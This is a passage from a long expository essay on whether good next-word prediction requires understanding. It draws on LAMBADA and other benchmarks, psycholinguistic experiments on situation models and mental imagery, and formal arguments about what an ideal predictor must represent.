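A small average gain can still matter to training. Over a trillion tokens, saving 0.02 bits per token comes to 2.5 gigabytes of compressed text. A network therefore gains something by learning to follow situations, but it gains far more from learning other things, and we should expect it to learn many of those first. Scheibner and colleagues observed slow progress on long contexts, which is consistent with this, though they didn't separate situational tokens from repeated ones.

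In 2020, *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* compared three early models with people and found that the models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially content words such as nouns and verbs. The study measured the models against people's guesses, not against what the author wrote, so it shows that the models differed from people but doesn't show that they predicted the text worse.

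### Tests made of words that need the passage

If averages hide the tokens that matter, one can test those tokens alone. Denis Paperno, Germán Kruszewski and colleagues did so in 2016 with LAMBADA, a set of about 10,000 passages from novels with the last word missing. They first discarded passages whose last word simple language models could predict. For each remaining passage, two people in turn had to guess the word correctly after reading the whole passage. Other people then guessed from the last sentence alone, and the passage stayed in the set only if ten such guesses failed. The missing words in LAMBADA are therefore ones that people can guess from the whole passage but not from its last sentence.

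In one passage, Julia tells a man with a cigarette that she has already focused on her friend and that he only has to click the shutter. In the last sentence, he throws away the cigarette and takes the "___". The missing word is "camera", which the passage hasn't mentioned before.

| Year | System | Last words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Language models in the original paper | under 1% |
| 2016 | Picking a capitalised word from the passage at random | 7% |
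| 2017 | Reading-comprehension networks that had to choose a word from the passage | 49% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 63% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 76%, or 86% after a few worked examples |
| 2022 | PaLM, a Google model | about 90% after a few worked examples |

The language models of 2016 predicted ordinary text decently but almost completely failed this test, which confirms that an average can hide such a failure. The test is now too easy to distinguish between leading models.

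The scores also show that the test still allowed some shortcuts. The missing word is often a name that has already appeared, which is why choosing a capitalised word at random beat every language model. The networks of 2017 raised the score from 7% to 49%, largely by picking the right name more often. They were good at using cues from dialogue and bad at passages that required outside knowledge, like the one about the camera. Other gains had little to do with the story. Many of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, and a filter that blocked very common words raised its score from 53% to 63%. The worked examples helped GPT-3 partly by showing it that the answer had to be a single word that ended the sentence.

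It is unclear how well people do on this test. OpenAI has given a human perplexity of 1 to 2, compared with 3 for GPT-3 when it is given no examples, but Shlegeris and colleagues point out that OpenAI cites no source. The human figure was probably a guess based on how the test was made.

Selecting tokens is difficult because a reader who understands a passage perfectly may still be unable to choose between several good words. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mary, who works in a hospital and deals with patients all day. If the text says that Mary is a "nurse", a predictor that expected "doctor" hasn't misunderstood the passage. LAMBADA avoids most such cases by requiring two readers to guess the author's word. Shen and colleagues used a looser filter to collect training data. They removed positions in long stories where the next word was a function word such as "of"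 or part of a stock phrase. That left about 45,000 positions where a good prediction usually requires keeping track of characters and events over several sentences.

### Scrambled text and future text

Another approach is to keep all the tokens but scramble the text. Mahoney did this with two novels and found that compression worsened more for the better compressors. He intended the letter swaps to disrupt vocabulary, the word swaps to disrupt grammar, and the phrase swaps to disrupt meaning. Comparing a predictor's results on the original and scrambled text cancels out whatever scrambling leaves intact, such as letter frequencies, so the difference shows how much the predictor relied on the order that was destroyed.

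A large drop in accuracy on scrambled text suggests that a predictor uses order, but it doesn't show why. Where swapped phrases join, words that rarely appear together end up side by side, so a program that knows only which words tend to be neighbours will also do worse. All of Mahoney's swaps are reversible and leave the information in the text unchanged, so a good enough predictor could work out the rule, undo the swaps and lose very little accuracy. A small drop could therefore mean either that the predictor never used order or that it undid the swaps.

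In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the writer Gwern Branwen proposes changing both the text and the score. He argues that compressing a fixed copy of Wikipedia mostly tests local regularities in the text. The prize also counts the size of the program, so a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte would need to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size. He would freeze each contest entry and then have it predict the edits that people make to Wikipedia over the following month or year. Nobody could memorise the answers, because they wouldn't exist yet, and a system would need to know something about the world to predict which facts will go out of date.

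Entrants would also see the current champion's predictions and would score only by improving on them. This removes the easy gains that every good model shares, which outweigh the situational tokens in an ordinary average. But nobody could tell from the score alone where the remaining gains came from. They could come, for example, from a better sense of how Wikipedia editors phrase things.

### Where to set the bar

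Mahoney proposed human-level prediction as the target for AI. If playing well means reaching that level, the claim that it requires understanding is hard to defend, because small models reached it while they were still poor at answering questions about what they read. The human score may be artificially bad, since people are untrained at the game and can't state probabilities, but that doesn't make the claim easier to defend. A person who understands a text and still scores badly shows that the score depends mostly on other things, and a system can be good at those without understanding much.

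If "well" means ideal prediction, the claim that prediction requires understanding is easier to defend but applies to no existing system. An ideal predictor would give the right probabilities in every context, including texts in which a hash appears before the words it was computed from. Nobody can say how far today's models are from the ideal, because the entropy of English is unknown.

Defenders of the claim can set the bar somewhere in between, and Hinton's "really accurately" suggests that he would set it well above GPT-2. But they need a reason for where they set it. If they raise it whenever a system clears it without understanding, no result could count against the claim.

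A better option is to specify which tokens a predictor has to get right instead of using a single score. The claim is then that a system must keep track of what is going on to predict the right word in every variation of the coin story, or in thousands of new passages like the one about the camera. This is much more plausible, and researchers can test it, but it is no longer about low log loss, which is the goal of training. If one token in 200 depends on the situation, a predictor could come within 0.02 bits per token of the ideal and still be wrong about where Ana will look.

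## Whether human readers predict by imagining the situation

Much of the appeal of the claim that prediction requires understanding comes from how reading feels. A reader of the story about Ana's coin may seem to see the room and know which drawer she will open, and may then suppose that any good predictor must do something similar. Because people often misjudge how their own minds work, psychologists have tested what readers do with a story by timing them and checking what they remember.

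### Keeping track of a story

The event-indexing model is an influential theory of how readers update a situation model, their record of what a text describes. Zwaan (2015) explains in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* that readers link each new event to earlier ones by what they share, such as a place, a character or a goal. An event with the same characters in the same room is easy to add. If the story jumps to another city, the reader has to update the situation model, which should slow reading down.

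Event segmentation theory, a rival, gives prediction a bigger role. According to this theory, readers use their current situation model to anticipate what will happen, and when their predictions start to fail, they replace it with a new one. If this is right, people do predict from a situation model, but they predict events rather than exact words.

Campos-Rojas and Ibáñez-Orellana (2025), in *Tracking the Impact of Age and Dimensional Shifts on Situation Model Updating*, looked for the slowdown with an eye tracker in Chile. Each participant read two stories of about 1,300 to 1,500 words, on subjects such as a castle tour or a hospital visit. Each story had twelve target sentences, which moved to a new place, moved to a different character, or did neither. The analysis covered 41 adults aged 18 to 30 and 38 aged 60 to 82. Both groups spent more total time on sentences with a shift, even after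 correcting for sentence length. The *t* values were 2.9 for place and 2.6 for character, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. But the first pass through these sentences took no longer than usual, and readers didn't jump back to earlier words more often.

This evidence is modest, because Bailey and Zacks had earlier shown the same stories to 77 people, one sentence at a time, and found no significant slowdown. Even a reader without a situation model might also slow down at a sentence about a new place, since such sentences tend to contain words the reader had no reason to expect.

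Memory experiments provide better evidence. In 1972, John Bransford and two colleagues had people listen to sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them". Later, many thought they had heard that the fish swam "beneath it". Both versions describe the same scene if the turtles are on the log, and people had remembered where things were but not the wording. When the turtles rested *beside* the log, changing "them" to "it" described a different scene, and people were better at noticing the change.

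Age also affects these two kinds of memory differently. The older Chileans were worse at recognising phrases from the stories but answered questions about the events as well as the younger ones did. Each story had only two true-or-false questions, so this test could have missed a small difference, but earlier studies had found the same pattern.

### Picturing objects

Readers could keep a record of where the turtles are without experiencing anything like seeing them. Zwaan made a stronger claim in a 2004 chapter called "The Immersed Experiencer", arguing that readers use words as cues for simulating an experience of the events, drawing on traces of what they have seen and done. The question of what a situation model is made of had come up in 1999, when a reviewer complained that the events in Zwaan's theory were "just empty nodes" and asked what was in them.

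That same year, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou suggested a way to tell a simulation from a list of statements. A pencil in a cup stands upright, while a pencil in a drawer lies flat. The statement that the pencil is in the cup doesn't include its orientation, but a mental picture would. Zwaan's student Rob Stanfield turned this idea into an experiment, which he and Zwaan published in 2001. Forty people read sentences of this kind, each followed by a drawing of an object, and pressed a key to say whether the sentence had mentioned the object. The drawing's orientation was irrelevant to the answer, but people took 838 milliseconds when it matched the orientation implied by the sentence and 882 when it didn't.

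In *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension*, Zwaan and Pecher (2012) repeated this experiment and similar ones on shape and colour. They ran each one twice online, with 152 to 176 people each time.

| What the sentence implies | Effect of a matching picture in the original studies | Effect in the two replications |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation (a pencil in a cup or a drawer) | 44 ms faster | 33 and 38 ms faster |
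| Shape (an eagle in the sky or in its nest) | 64 ms faster | 57 and 70 ms faster |
| Colour (a steak in a butcher's window) | 138 and 154 ms slower, in two studies | 157 and 85 ms faster |

The original researcher found that people responded more slowly to matching colours and interpreted this as support for simulation. Zwaan and Pecher found that people responded faster and interpreted that as support too. Because the theory can accommodate both results, neither gives it much support.

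Larger and better-controlled studies have since found that some of these effects are more dependable than others. *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025) tested nearly 4,000 people and found no compelling evidence that matching orientation helps. The evidence for colour is stronger. In earlier experiments, a matching picture was correlated with the right answer, so people could have used the match as a hint. Van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues (2024) removed this correlation in *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers* and still found strong evidence that matching colours speed up responses.

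Readers therefore probably represent some visual details that a text only implies. But someone could know that an eagle in the sky has its wings spread without imagining being under it. Unlike its shape and colour, an object's apparent distance depends on where the viewer is. Speed, Mak and McRae (2026) tested distance in *Investigating mental simulation during sentence comprehension in aphantasia*, using pictures of near and faraway objects. Contrary to earlier work, they found no advantage for pictures that matched the distance implied by the sentence.

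### Moving a hand with the sentence

If readers imagine taking part in a scene, sentences about movement might affect how they move. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak had people judge whether sentences made sense, and answer by moving a hand towards or away from their body. In one experiment with 35 people, responses were faster when the hand moved in the same direction as the action in the sentence. For example, "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement towards the reader. The effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time. The result became standard evidence that understanding language involves the body.

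Both of them later joined Zwaan and dozens of other researchers to test a version of the effect in 18 laboratories. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 1,278 people. Each person held down a key in the middle of a sideways keyboard while listening to a sentence. If the sentence made sense, they let go and pressed a key nearer their body or further away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The computer measured how quickly they let go. Before collecting data, the team declared that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to be interesting, and that only one above 100 milliseconds would be consistent with the earlier studies.

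These are the average times for the 903 native English speakers:

| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| "Art handed you the pen" | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| "You handed Art the pen" | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

When people moved in the same direction as the pen, they were one millisecond faster for the first kind of sentence and one millisecond slower for the second. No laboratory found a statistically significant effect, and the average effect was essentially zero.

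*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, disputes what this means. It points out that in almost every laboratory the results form two clusters, one in which a matching direction helped and one in which it hurt, and that these cancel out on average. It also notes that the procedure was complicated. Some link between language and movement is therefore still possible, but the original theory didn't predict that a matching direction would slow many people down. According to *Sentence-based mental simulations*, even if the effect were real, people might be reacting to words near the end of the sentence, such as "to you", without simulating the whole event.

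Morey and colleagues warn against concluding too much from the failure of one type of experiment. Brain scans, for example, still show activity in movement areas while people process language. But this activity could accompany understanding without being necessary for it, and the scans don't show that readers use the activity to predict the next word.

### Readers who can't picture anything

About 4% of people have aphantasia, which means they can't deliberately form mental images. They don't report trouble understanding language, which suggests that readers can understand a story without picturing it.

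In *The role of visual imagery in story reading*, Speed, Eekhof and Mak gave a short story to 47 people with aphantasia and 51 without. Those with aphantasia were less absorbed in the story and felt less sympathy for the characters. But one of the researchers says in PsyPost's *new aphantasia research sheds light on the role of visual imagery* that the two groups liked and remembered the story equally well. Conscious imagery seems to matter more for the experience of reading than for following the plot.

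*Mental Simulations and Action Language Are Impaired in Individuals with Aphantasia* (2024), by contrast, provides the best support here for the idea that imagining helps people predict. It compared 17 people with aphantasia and 17 without as they read sentences about hand actions, such as pulling a hair off one's arm. The researchers stimulated the brain with magnetic pulses and measured the response in the right index finger, which shows how ready the brain is to move it. Reading about hand actions didn't have the usual effect on this response in people with aphantasia. They were also worse at choosing the word that best fitted a sentence, a task much closer to next-word prediction than remembering a story is. However, the groups were small, and a difference between them doesn't show that the missing imagery caused the worse choices.

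People with aphantasia may still simulate scenes unconsciously. In *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, Speed, Geraerds and McRae (2025) showed 30 people with aphantasia and 29 without pairs of words, such as "bull" and "horns", and asked whether the second named a physical part of the first. For some participants, the wrong pairs were unrelated, such as "apple" and "cloud", so they could say yes whenever the two words seemed to go together. For others, the wrong pairs were related, such as "banana" and "chimpanzee", so they had to think about the things themselves. Participants who saw related wrong pairs took longer to respond when the right answer was yes, 956 milliseconds against 819, and the slowdown was similar with and without aphantasia. For these participants, ratings of visual features, such as whether the part appears in one's first mental image of the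 thing, helped to predict response times both with and without aphantasia.

The two groups also showed the same pattern in the experiments on colour and distance. Both responded faster when the colour of a picture matched the sentence, and neither showed an effect of distance. The researchers conclude that people simulate the look of things without choosing to or being aware of it, but they acknowledge that people with aphantasia might be using knowledge stored in some non-visual form. An unconscious simulation of a muddy brown dog is also hard to distinguish from a record that includes the dog's colour. If "imagining" means only an unconscious process like this, readers may well do it, but it is not the vivid experience that made the argument about prediction appealing.

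### Understanding without predicting, and the reverse

In 2016, the psychologists Falk Huettig and Nivedita Mani argued that prediction helps people understand language but is "probably not" necessary. In their view, much of the evidence for prediction comes from experiments with unusually predictable sentences and slow, clear speech, and some people who predict little still understand what they hear.

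This doesn't refute Hinton's claim that good prediction requires understanding, because that claim allows for understanding without prediction. Evidence against it would have to show people choosing the right words without understanding the text.

In the Moses illusion, which Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described in 1981, people read a question fluently and give the expected word without noticing who is in the scene. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. Their answer doesn't reveal the mistake, because "two" would also be correct if the question were about Noah. They still use a rough idea of the situation, with an ark and pairs of animals, so the illusion shows that a faulty situation model can be good enough, but not that people can do without one.

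Zwaan gives the example of someone reading that a high jumper jumped over a bar and injured his neck. A reader who knows nothing about sport can still answer "by jumping over a bar" when asked how the injury happened. A reader who has watched high jumping will infer that the jumper went over backwards and landed on his neck, and one who has done it may feel his pain. Zwaan accepts that a shallow understanding is often enough to get by, and that readers may sometimes form no detailed simulation at all.

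Another famous passage begins "The procedure is actually quite simple" and describes arranging things into groups without saying what the things are. Readers can follow the grammar of each sentence and could probably guess many of the small words, but they have almost no idea what the passage is about until they see the title, "Washing Clothes". The title should make words such as "detergent" much easier to predict. For people too, then, a situation model probably helps in predicting some words far more than others.

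### Better predictors, worse models of readers

Psychologists also use language models to study human prediction. People read expected words faster, so if a model's probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, the reader should slow down at words the model gives a low probability. In some experiments, each key press reveals the next word and the computer records the time between presses. In others, an eye tracker records how long people look at each word. Researchers then check how much better they can explain the reading times when they add the model's probabilities to simpler facts such as each word's length and frequency.

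For years, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Oh and Linzen report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that studies since about 2022 have found the opposite. Better prediction still makes a model more like human readers up to a point, after which it makes the model less like them.

They attribute much of this to what the models know. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers have never heard this or have forgotten it. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of twelve. Proper names are far more predictable to models than to human readers, and the gap is wider for larger models. Training a model on some biology or physics text makes it a better match for readers who know the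 subject, but training it on too much makes the match worse again.

The other cause is the models' better recall of the text itself, such as the names in a long Russian novel. People struggle to work out who ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and the models' probabilities don't reflect that difficulty. People also have a lot of trouble with "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. The models' probabilities drop only modestly there, possibly because models can track several readings of a sentence at once.

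Oh and Linzen call the evidence for these explanations preliminary. Several studies found that models fit reading times better when they are trained on less text or have weaker access to earlier words. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that a more human-like memory made the fit worse. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the best fit comes from models that behave like n-gram models, which predict each word from only the few words before it. People are sensitive to much longer contexts, so a good fit to reading times does not show that a model follows the story as a reader does.

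These results undermine the inference that any good predictor must predict the way people do. Today's language models predict better than people partly because they remember more facts and more of the exact wording, not because they are better at imagining scenes. But the results don't show that language models lack situation models. A person with a perfect memory would also find the names in a Russian novel less surprising than other readers do, and could still follow the plot in the ordinary way.

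People's predictions also tend to be broader than a model's. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born still expects a city, and reads a plausible but wrong city more easily than an unrelated word. Oh and Linzen suspect that models spread probability less widely in such cases, because training rewards them only for predicting the exact word that came next.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and it settles on some predictions in earlier layers than others. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) compared this process more directly with human reading, using ten models and eight collections of English reading times. Among equally surprising words, people read those that the models settled on in later layers more slowly. Some words therefore seem to take more work for both people and models, though the extra work could be anything from sorting out the grammar to remembering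 which characters are present.

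## What a perfect predictor must represent

An ideal predictor must distinguish between two texts whenever the probabilities of what comes next differ. This can be proved mathematically, whereas experiments on readers can't show what every predictor must do. The probabilities often differ because the texts describe different situations.

### Texts with the same future

Call the text so far a history. Two histories *h* and *h*′ are equivalent if every possible continuation *c* has the same probability after both:

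P(*c* | *h*) = P(*c* | *h*′) for every *c*

This sorts all histories into groups. Knowing which group a text's history belongs to is enough to predict the rest of the text as well as possible.

A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything relevant to a question. The group is the minimal sufficient statistic here, because you can work it out from any other. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief state" for any summary that is sufficient for the whole future. The term comes from research on agents that see only part of their surroundings, where it usually means a list of probabilities for what the hidden part might be.

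*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) describes how next-token probabilities and the probabilities of longer continuations determine each other. So if a continuation is more likely after one history than after another, an ideal predictor must give different next-token probabilities for the two histories at some point in that continuation.

### A coin in one of two drawers

Imagine a writer who produces very simple stories. The writer picks one of two drawers at random, puts a coin in it without telling the reader, and then adds sentences of three kinds:

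- "A rattle came from the left drawer", or the same with "right". The sentence names the drawer with the coin 80% of the time.
- "Ben moved the coin to the other drawer."
- "The coin was in the left drawer", or the same with "right". This is always true and ends the story.

Each new sentence is a rattle 60% of the time, a move 20% and an ending 20%, regardless of what came before.

To predict the ending, a reader needs the probability that the coin is on the left. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) describes the standard method. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis after each observation, and the prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. A rattle on the left multiplies the odds of "left" by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a rattle on the right divides them by 4. When Ben moves the coin, the odds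 invert, so 4 to 1 becomes 1 to 4. The odds of "left" are therefore always 4ᵈ to 1, where *d* is an integer that starts at 0. It rises by one with each rattle on the left, falls by one with each rattle on the right, and changes sign when Ben moves the coin.

| Story so far | *d* | Probability that the coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Left rattle | 1 | 0.80 |
| Left rattle, left rattle, right rattle | 1 | 0.80 |
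| Right rattle, move | 1 | 0.80 |
| Left rattle, move | −1 | 0.20 |
| Left rattle, left rattle | 2 | 0.94 |

The top three histories differ in wording and even in length, but they are equivalent. Ten sentences without an ending can form 59,049 histories, which fall into only 21 groups, one for each value of *d* from −10 to 10. A perfect predictor must distinguish all 21 groups, because each value of *d* gives the ending a different probability. This number is a bare situation model. It represents how sure a careful reader should be about where the coin is, although no sentence in the story mentions it.

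*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves how much a predictor loses when it can't distinguish histories that require different predictions. Suppose a predictor can't tell "left rattle" from "left rattle, move", and both are equally common. Its best option is to give "left" a probability of 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. Its log loss on the word that names the drawer is then 1 bit, compared with an average of 0.72 for the ideal predictor, so it loses 0.28 bits on average. A predictor that ignores the move and still gives "left" a probability of 0.8 loses an average of 1.2 bits more than the ideal predictor on endings that follow a left rattle and a move. If the story had stated where the coin was at the start, a predictor that merged the two cases would lose a full bit.

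### Keeping the whole text instead

The proof requires a perfect predictor to make different predictions for histories in different groups, but the predictor's internal state can differ between histories in the same group. The full text is also a sufficient statistic, because it omits nothing. A predictor could store every sentence, keep no running record of the coin, and work out *d* from scratch whenever it reaches "The coin was in the". Its probability for "left" at that point would still reveal *d* exactly.

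Transformers can work in this way because they can look back at every earlier token. Teoh and colleagues point out that next-token training therefore puts no pressure on them to compress the past into a compact state. They compare this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which accurately predicted how the sky looks from Earth but used a convoluted model that put the Moon twice as close at some times as at others. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) likewise notes that a language model may represent two histories differently because of their order or formatting, even when they justify the same beliefs.

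The mathematics therefore supports only the claim that whatever the text reveals about the situation must affect a perfect predictor's predictions wherever it is relevant. This does not establish that the predictor must have a situation model. It could keep a record of the situation, but it could also recalculate what it needs each time or, in principle, use an impossibly large table.

### The next token and the rest of the story

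At the end of any sentence in the coin stories, the next word is "A" with probability 0.6, and "Ben" or "The" with probability 0.2 each. These probabilities are the same for every value of *d*, so all histories give the same prediction for the next token at that point, even though they give different predictions for how the story will end. The coin's location first affects the prediction five words later, at "left" or "right".

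Hong calls a summary "predictive sufficient" if it determines the probabilities of the next token, and notes that sufficiency for several tokens is a stronger condition. At the end of a sentence in these stories, an empty summary is enough to predict the next token. A reader who could never look back at the page would need to remember *d* through the next five words, but a transformer doesn't have to store the coin because it can recover it from the text when needed. So a researcher who finds no trace of the coin in a network at the end of a sentence can't conclude that the network will get the ending wrong.

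Teoh and colleagues propose closing this gap with a second training goal: the network must also predict its own next internal state from its current one and the next token. They prove that if a network meets both goals perfectly, each of its states is sufficient for predicting all the text that follows, because one could generate that text from the state alone by repeatedly reading off a token and updating the state.

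### What leaves no trace in the text

If the coin is silver in some stories and copper in others, but the metal never affects the words, then the word probabilities are the same in both kinds of story. An ideal predictor then has no reason to represent the metal, though Ana might still care about it when she tries to spend the coin. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, states more generally that a summary can be good enough for predicting observations and still lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

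Some results also describe how a network would represent the things that do affect the text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. It proves that, under certain conditions, a perfectly trained network's internal activity is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. For the coin, the corresponding quantity is the logarithm of the odds, which is 2*d* bits, and each rattle moves it by a step of the same size. This would help explain why simple probes, small classifiers that read facts off a network's activity, can work.

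The conditions are demanding, though. The text must determine the concepts almost completely, and the context must influence the next token only through them, so the "concepts" would have to include grammar and any wording the writer is likely to repeat. Liu and colleagues say that some concepts, such as a speaker's unspoken intent, may not show in the text.

### The writer's situation

An ideal predictor recovers the state of whatever process writes the text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, treat each text as the work of a speaker with certain beliefs. The predictor has no direct access to these beliefs, so its probabilities average over all possible speakers. Their example is "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago", which is more likely to come from a legendary Viking than from someone reviewing a coffee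 maker on Reddit. In their model, speakers say only what they believe, though their beliefs may be false.

Suppose a story says that the coin is in the left drawer and that Ben then moves it to the right one. If one writer in ten forgets the move, the ideal predictor gives "left" a probability of 0.1 at the end of the story. The probability should be higher if the writer has already made a similar slip. The predictor must therefore represent both where the coin is and where the writer thinks it is, much as it must represent where Ana thinks it is in the original story. To predict a suspect's false statement to the police, it must also take account of what the suspect wants them to believe.

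Predicting errors and lies can therefore take more understanding than predicting the truth. But the truth affects the predictions only through what people write. If everyone who writes about a subject shares the same mistake, and nothing else they write reveals it, an ideal predictor will repeat the mistake with complete confidence.

### Prediction and intervention

Suppose a set of stories mentions only which drawer Ben locked and where the coin turned out to be, and the coin is in the locked drawer 90% of the time. Ben may choose the drawer because he has a good idea of where the coin is. Or he may lock a drawer at random, and Ana, who has a key, then usually puts her coin in it. Both explanations produce the same stories with the same probabilities.

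Suppose Ana puts a coin in one of two drawers, Ben locks one of them, and the coin is in the locked drawer 90% of the time. Either Ana picks a drawer at random and Ben usually locks that one, or Ben locks a drawer at random and Ana usually puts the coin there. If someone forced Ben to lock the left drawer, the coin would be in it only half the time under the first explanation, but 90% of the time under the second. After reading "Ben locked the left drawer", a perfect predictor gives a probability of 0.9 that the coin is in that drawer under both explanations, so its predictions can't reveal which is right.

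According to Kim, it is a standard result of causal inference that being able to predict what happens is not enough to determine what would happen under a different action, unless one adds assumptions or data from interventions. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) proves a version of this result for systems of AI agents in which hidden factors influence both the choice of action and its outcome. A model of such a system can predict the recorded events accurately and still be wrong about the effect of an action.

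The problem disappears when the record includes everything the actor relied on, as *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) points out for some robots and simulators. In the example, the stories would only need to say where the coin was when Ben turned the key. Ordinary text also describes many interventions, because people write about experiments, repairs and accidents, and explain what caused what. An ideal predictor of such text would represent many causes because writers reported them, but the ability to predict does not by itself supply the ones they left out.

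### Whether text reveals meaning

Bender and Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from the form of text alone. William Merrill and colleagues have examined this claim mathematically, with some results supporting it and others opposing it.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from computer programs. Programmers often write checks that two expressions are equal, and these checks usually pass, so code contains evidence about what expressions mean. The paper considers a learner that can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, these queries are enough to represent its meaning. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then uses that string's position as the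 meaning, so "2+6" and "4+4" get the same number.

The method can fail when the value depends on context. For example, a family of programs might check whether a number *n* is less than *M*, where *M* is fixed but hidden and may be infinite. If *M* is infinite, the check always returns "true", but no finite number of tests can establish that *M* is infinite. A learner who has gotten "true" for every *n* up to a million can't rule out that *M* is a million and one.

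This limit concerns learning, so it doesn't apply to an ideal predictor, which has the right probabilities by definition. The limit also applies outside text, since someone who ran these programs without being told *M* would still see only a finite number of results. The standard is also strict, because it allows no errors on any number, however large. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, although they expect it to be harder than code.

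The 2022 paper instead examines what an ideal predictor's probabilities reveal about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be in the left or the right drawer of a desk, and the only sentences are "It's on the left", "It's on the right" and "It's in the desk". Each speaker believes two of them. After "It's on the left", the speaker is equally likely to repeat it or say "It's in the desk", so each has a probability of 0.5. After "It's in the desk", the probability of a repetition is also 0.5, but the probability of "It's on the left" is only 0.25, because half of these speakers think the coin is on the right. Merrill and colleagues prove that, for such speakers, a sentence *x* entails *y* exactly when P(*xy*) = P(*xx*).

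People don't talk like that, so the paper also considers speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers do. For them, *x* entails *y* exactly when

P(*xy*) / P(*x*, end) = P(*yy*) / P(*y*, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops. Each side compares saying *y* with saying nothing more. On the right, *y* is pure repetition and adds no information. If the two sides are equal, *y* adds no information after *x* either, so *x* must already imply it. An erratum later added an exception, since the equation can also hold when *y* nearly contradicts *x*.

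The proof needs an ideal predictor because it uses P(*yy*), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. Such texts are so rare that a predictor could get their probabilities completely wrong with almost no effect on its average log loss. Counting sentences in a large collection of text can't replace the ideal predictor because it would require too much text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing pairs of four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that testing pairs of ten-word sentences would take ten million times as many.

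*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless tested the formula on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. The formula detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. The theory assumed that people avoid saying what they have already implied, but the models gave entailed sentences higher scores than others. On the broad collections, models with lower log loss were also better at separating entailed pairs from the rest.

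The researchers then found that between 0.2% and 1.9% of the sentences people write, depending on the type of text, followed logically from the five sentences before them. Purely informative speakers would produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000. People repeat themselves for emphasis and sum up what they have said. One restaurant review, for example, complains at length about watery oysters and ends "Fairly disappointed in the oysters". The models had learned this habit, which the theory left out. Their probabilities carry some information about entailment, though part of the effect might come from simpler cues, such as words that the two sentences share. The proof shows that an ideal predictor's probabilities would contain this information for one kind of speaker, but not that a predictor uses it to reason.

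### Why the theorem about agents doesn't settle the matter

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a model of its environment, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. This sounds like the necessity claim.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a drawer jams on some unknown share of pulls. The agent can press a red button and succeed if the drawer jams at most ten times in the next fifty pulls, or press a blue button and succeed if it jams more often. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. By changing the number ten and noting where the agent switches buttons, an observer can estimate how often the drawer jams without looking inside the agent. If *P* is the true probability, the agent can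 handle goals with up to *n* steps, and it fails at most a share *δ* more often than the best possible agent, then the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

If a drawer jams half the time and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 with 51 steps and 0.01 with 5,001. An agent can still fail to learn very rare outcomes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe.

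A base model has no goals of this kind, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, but that result doesn't apply to a next-token predictor either. The agent's choices reveal only which action it prefers, whereas a predictor has to output probabilities, and an ideal predictor's probabilities are already an exact model of how the text will continue. They model the situation behind the text only as far as it affects the words.

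## What trained language models represent about the situation

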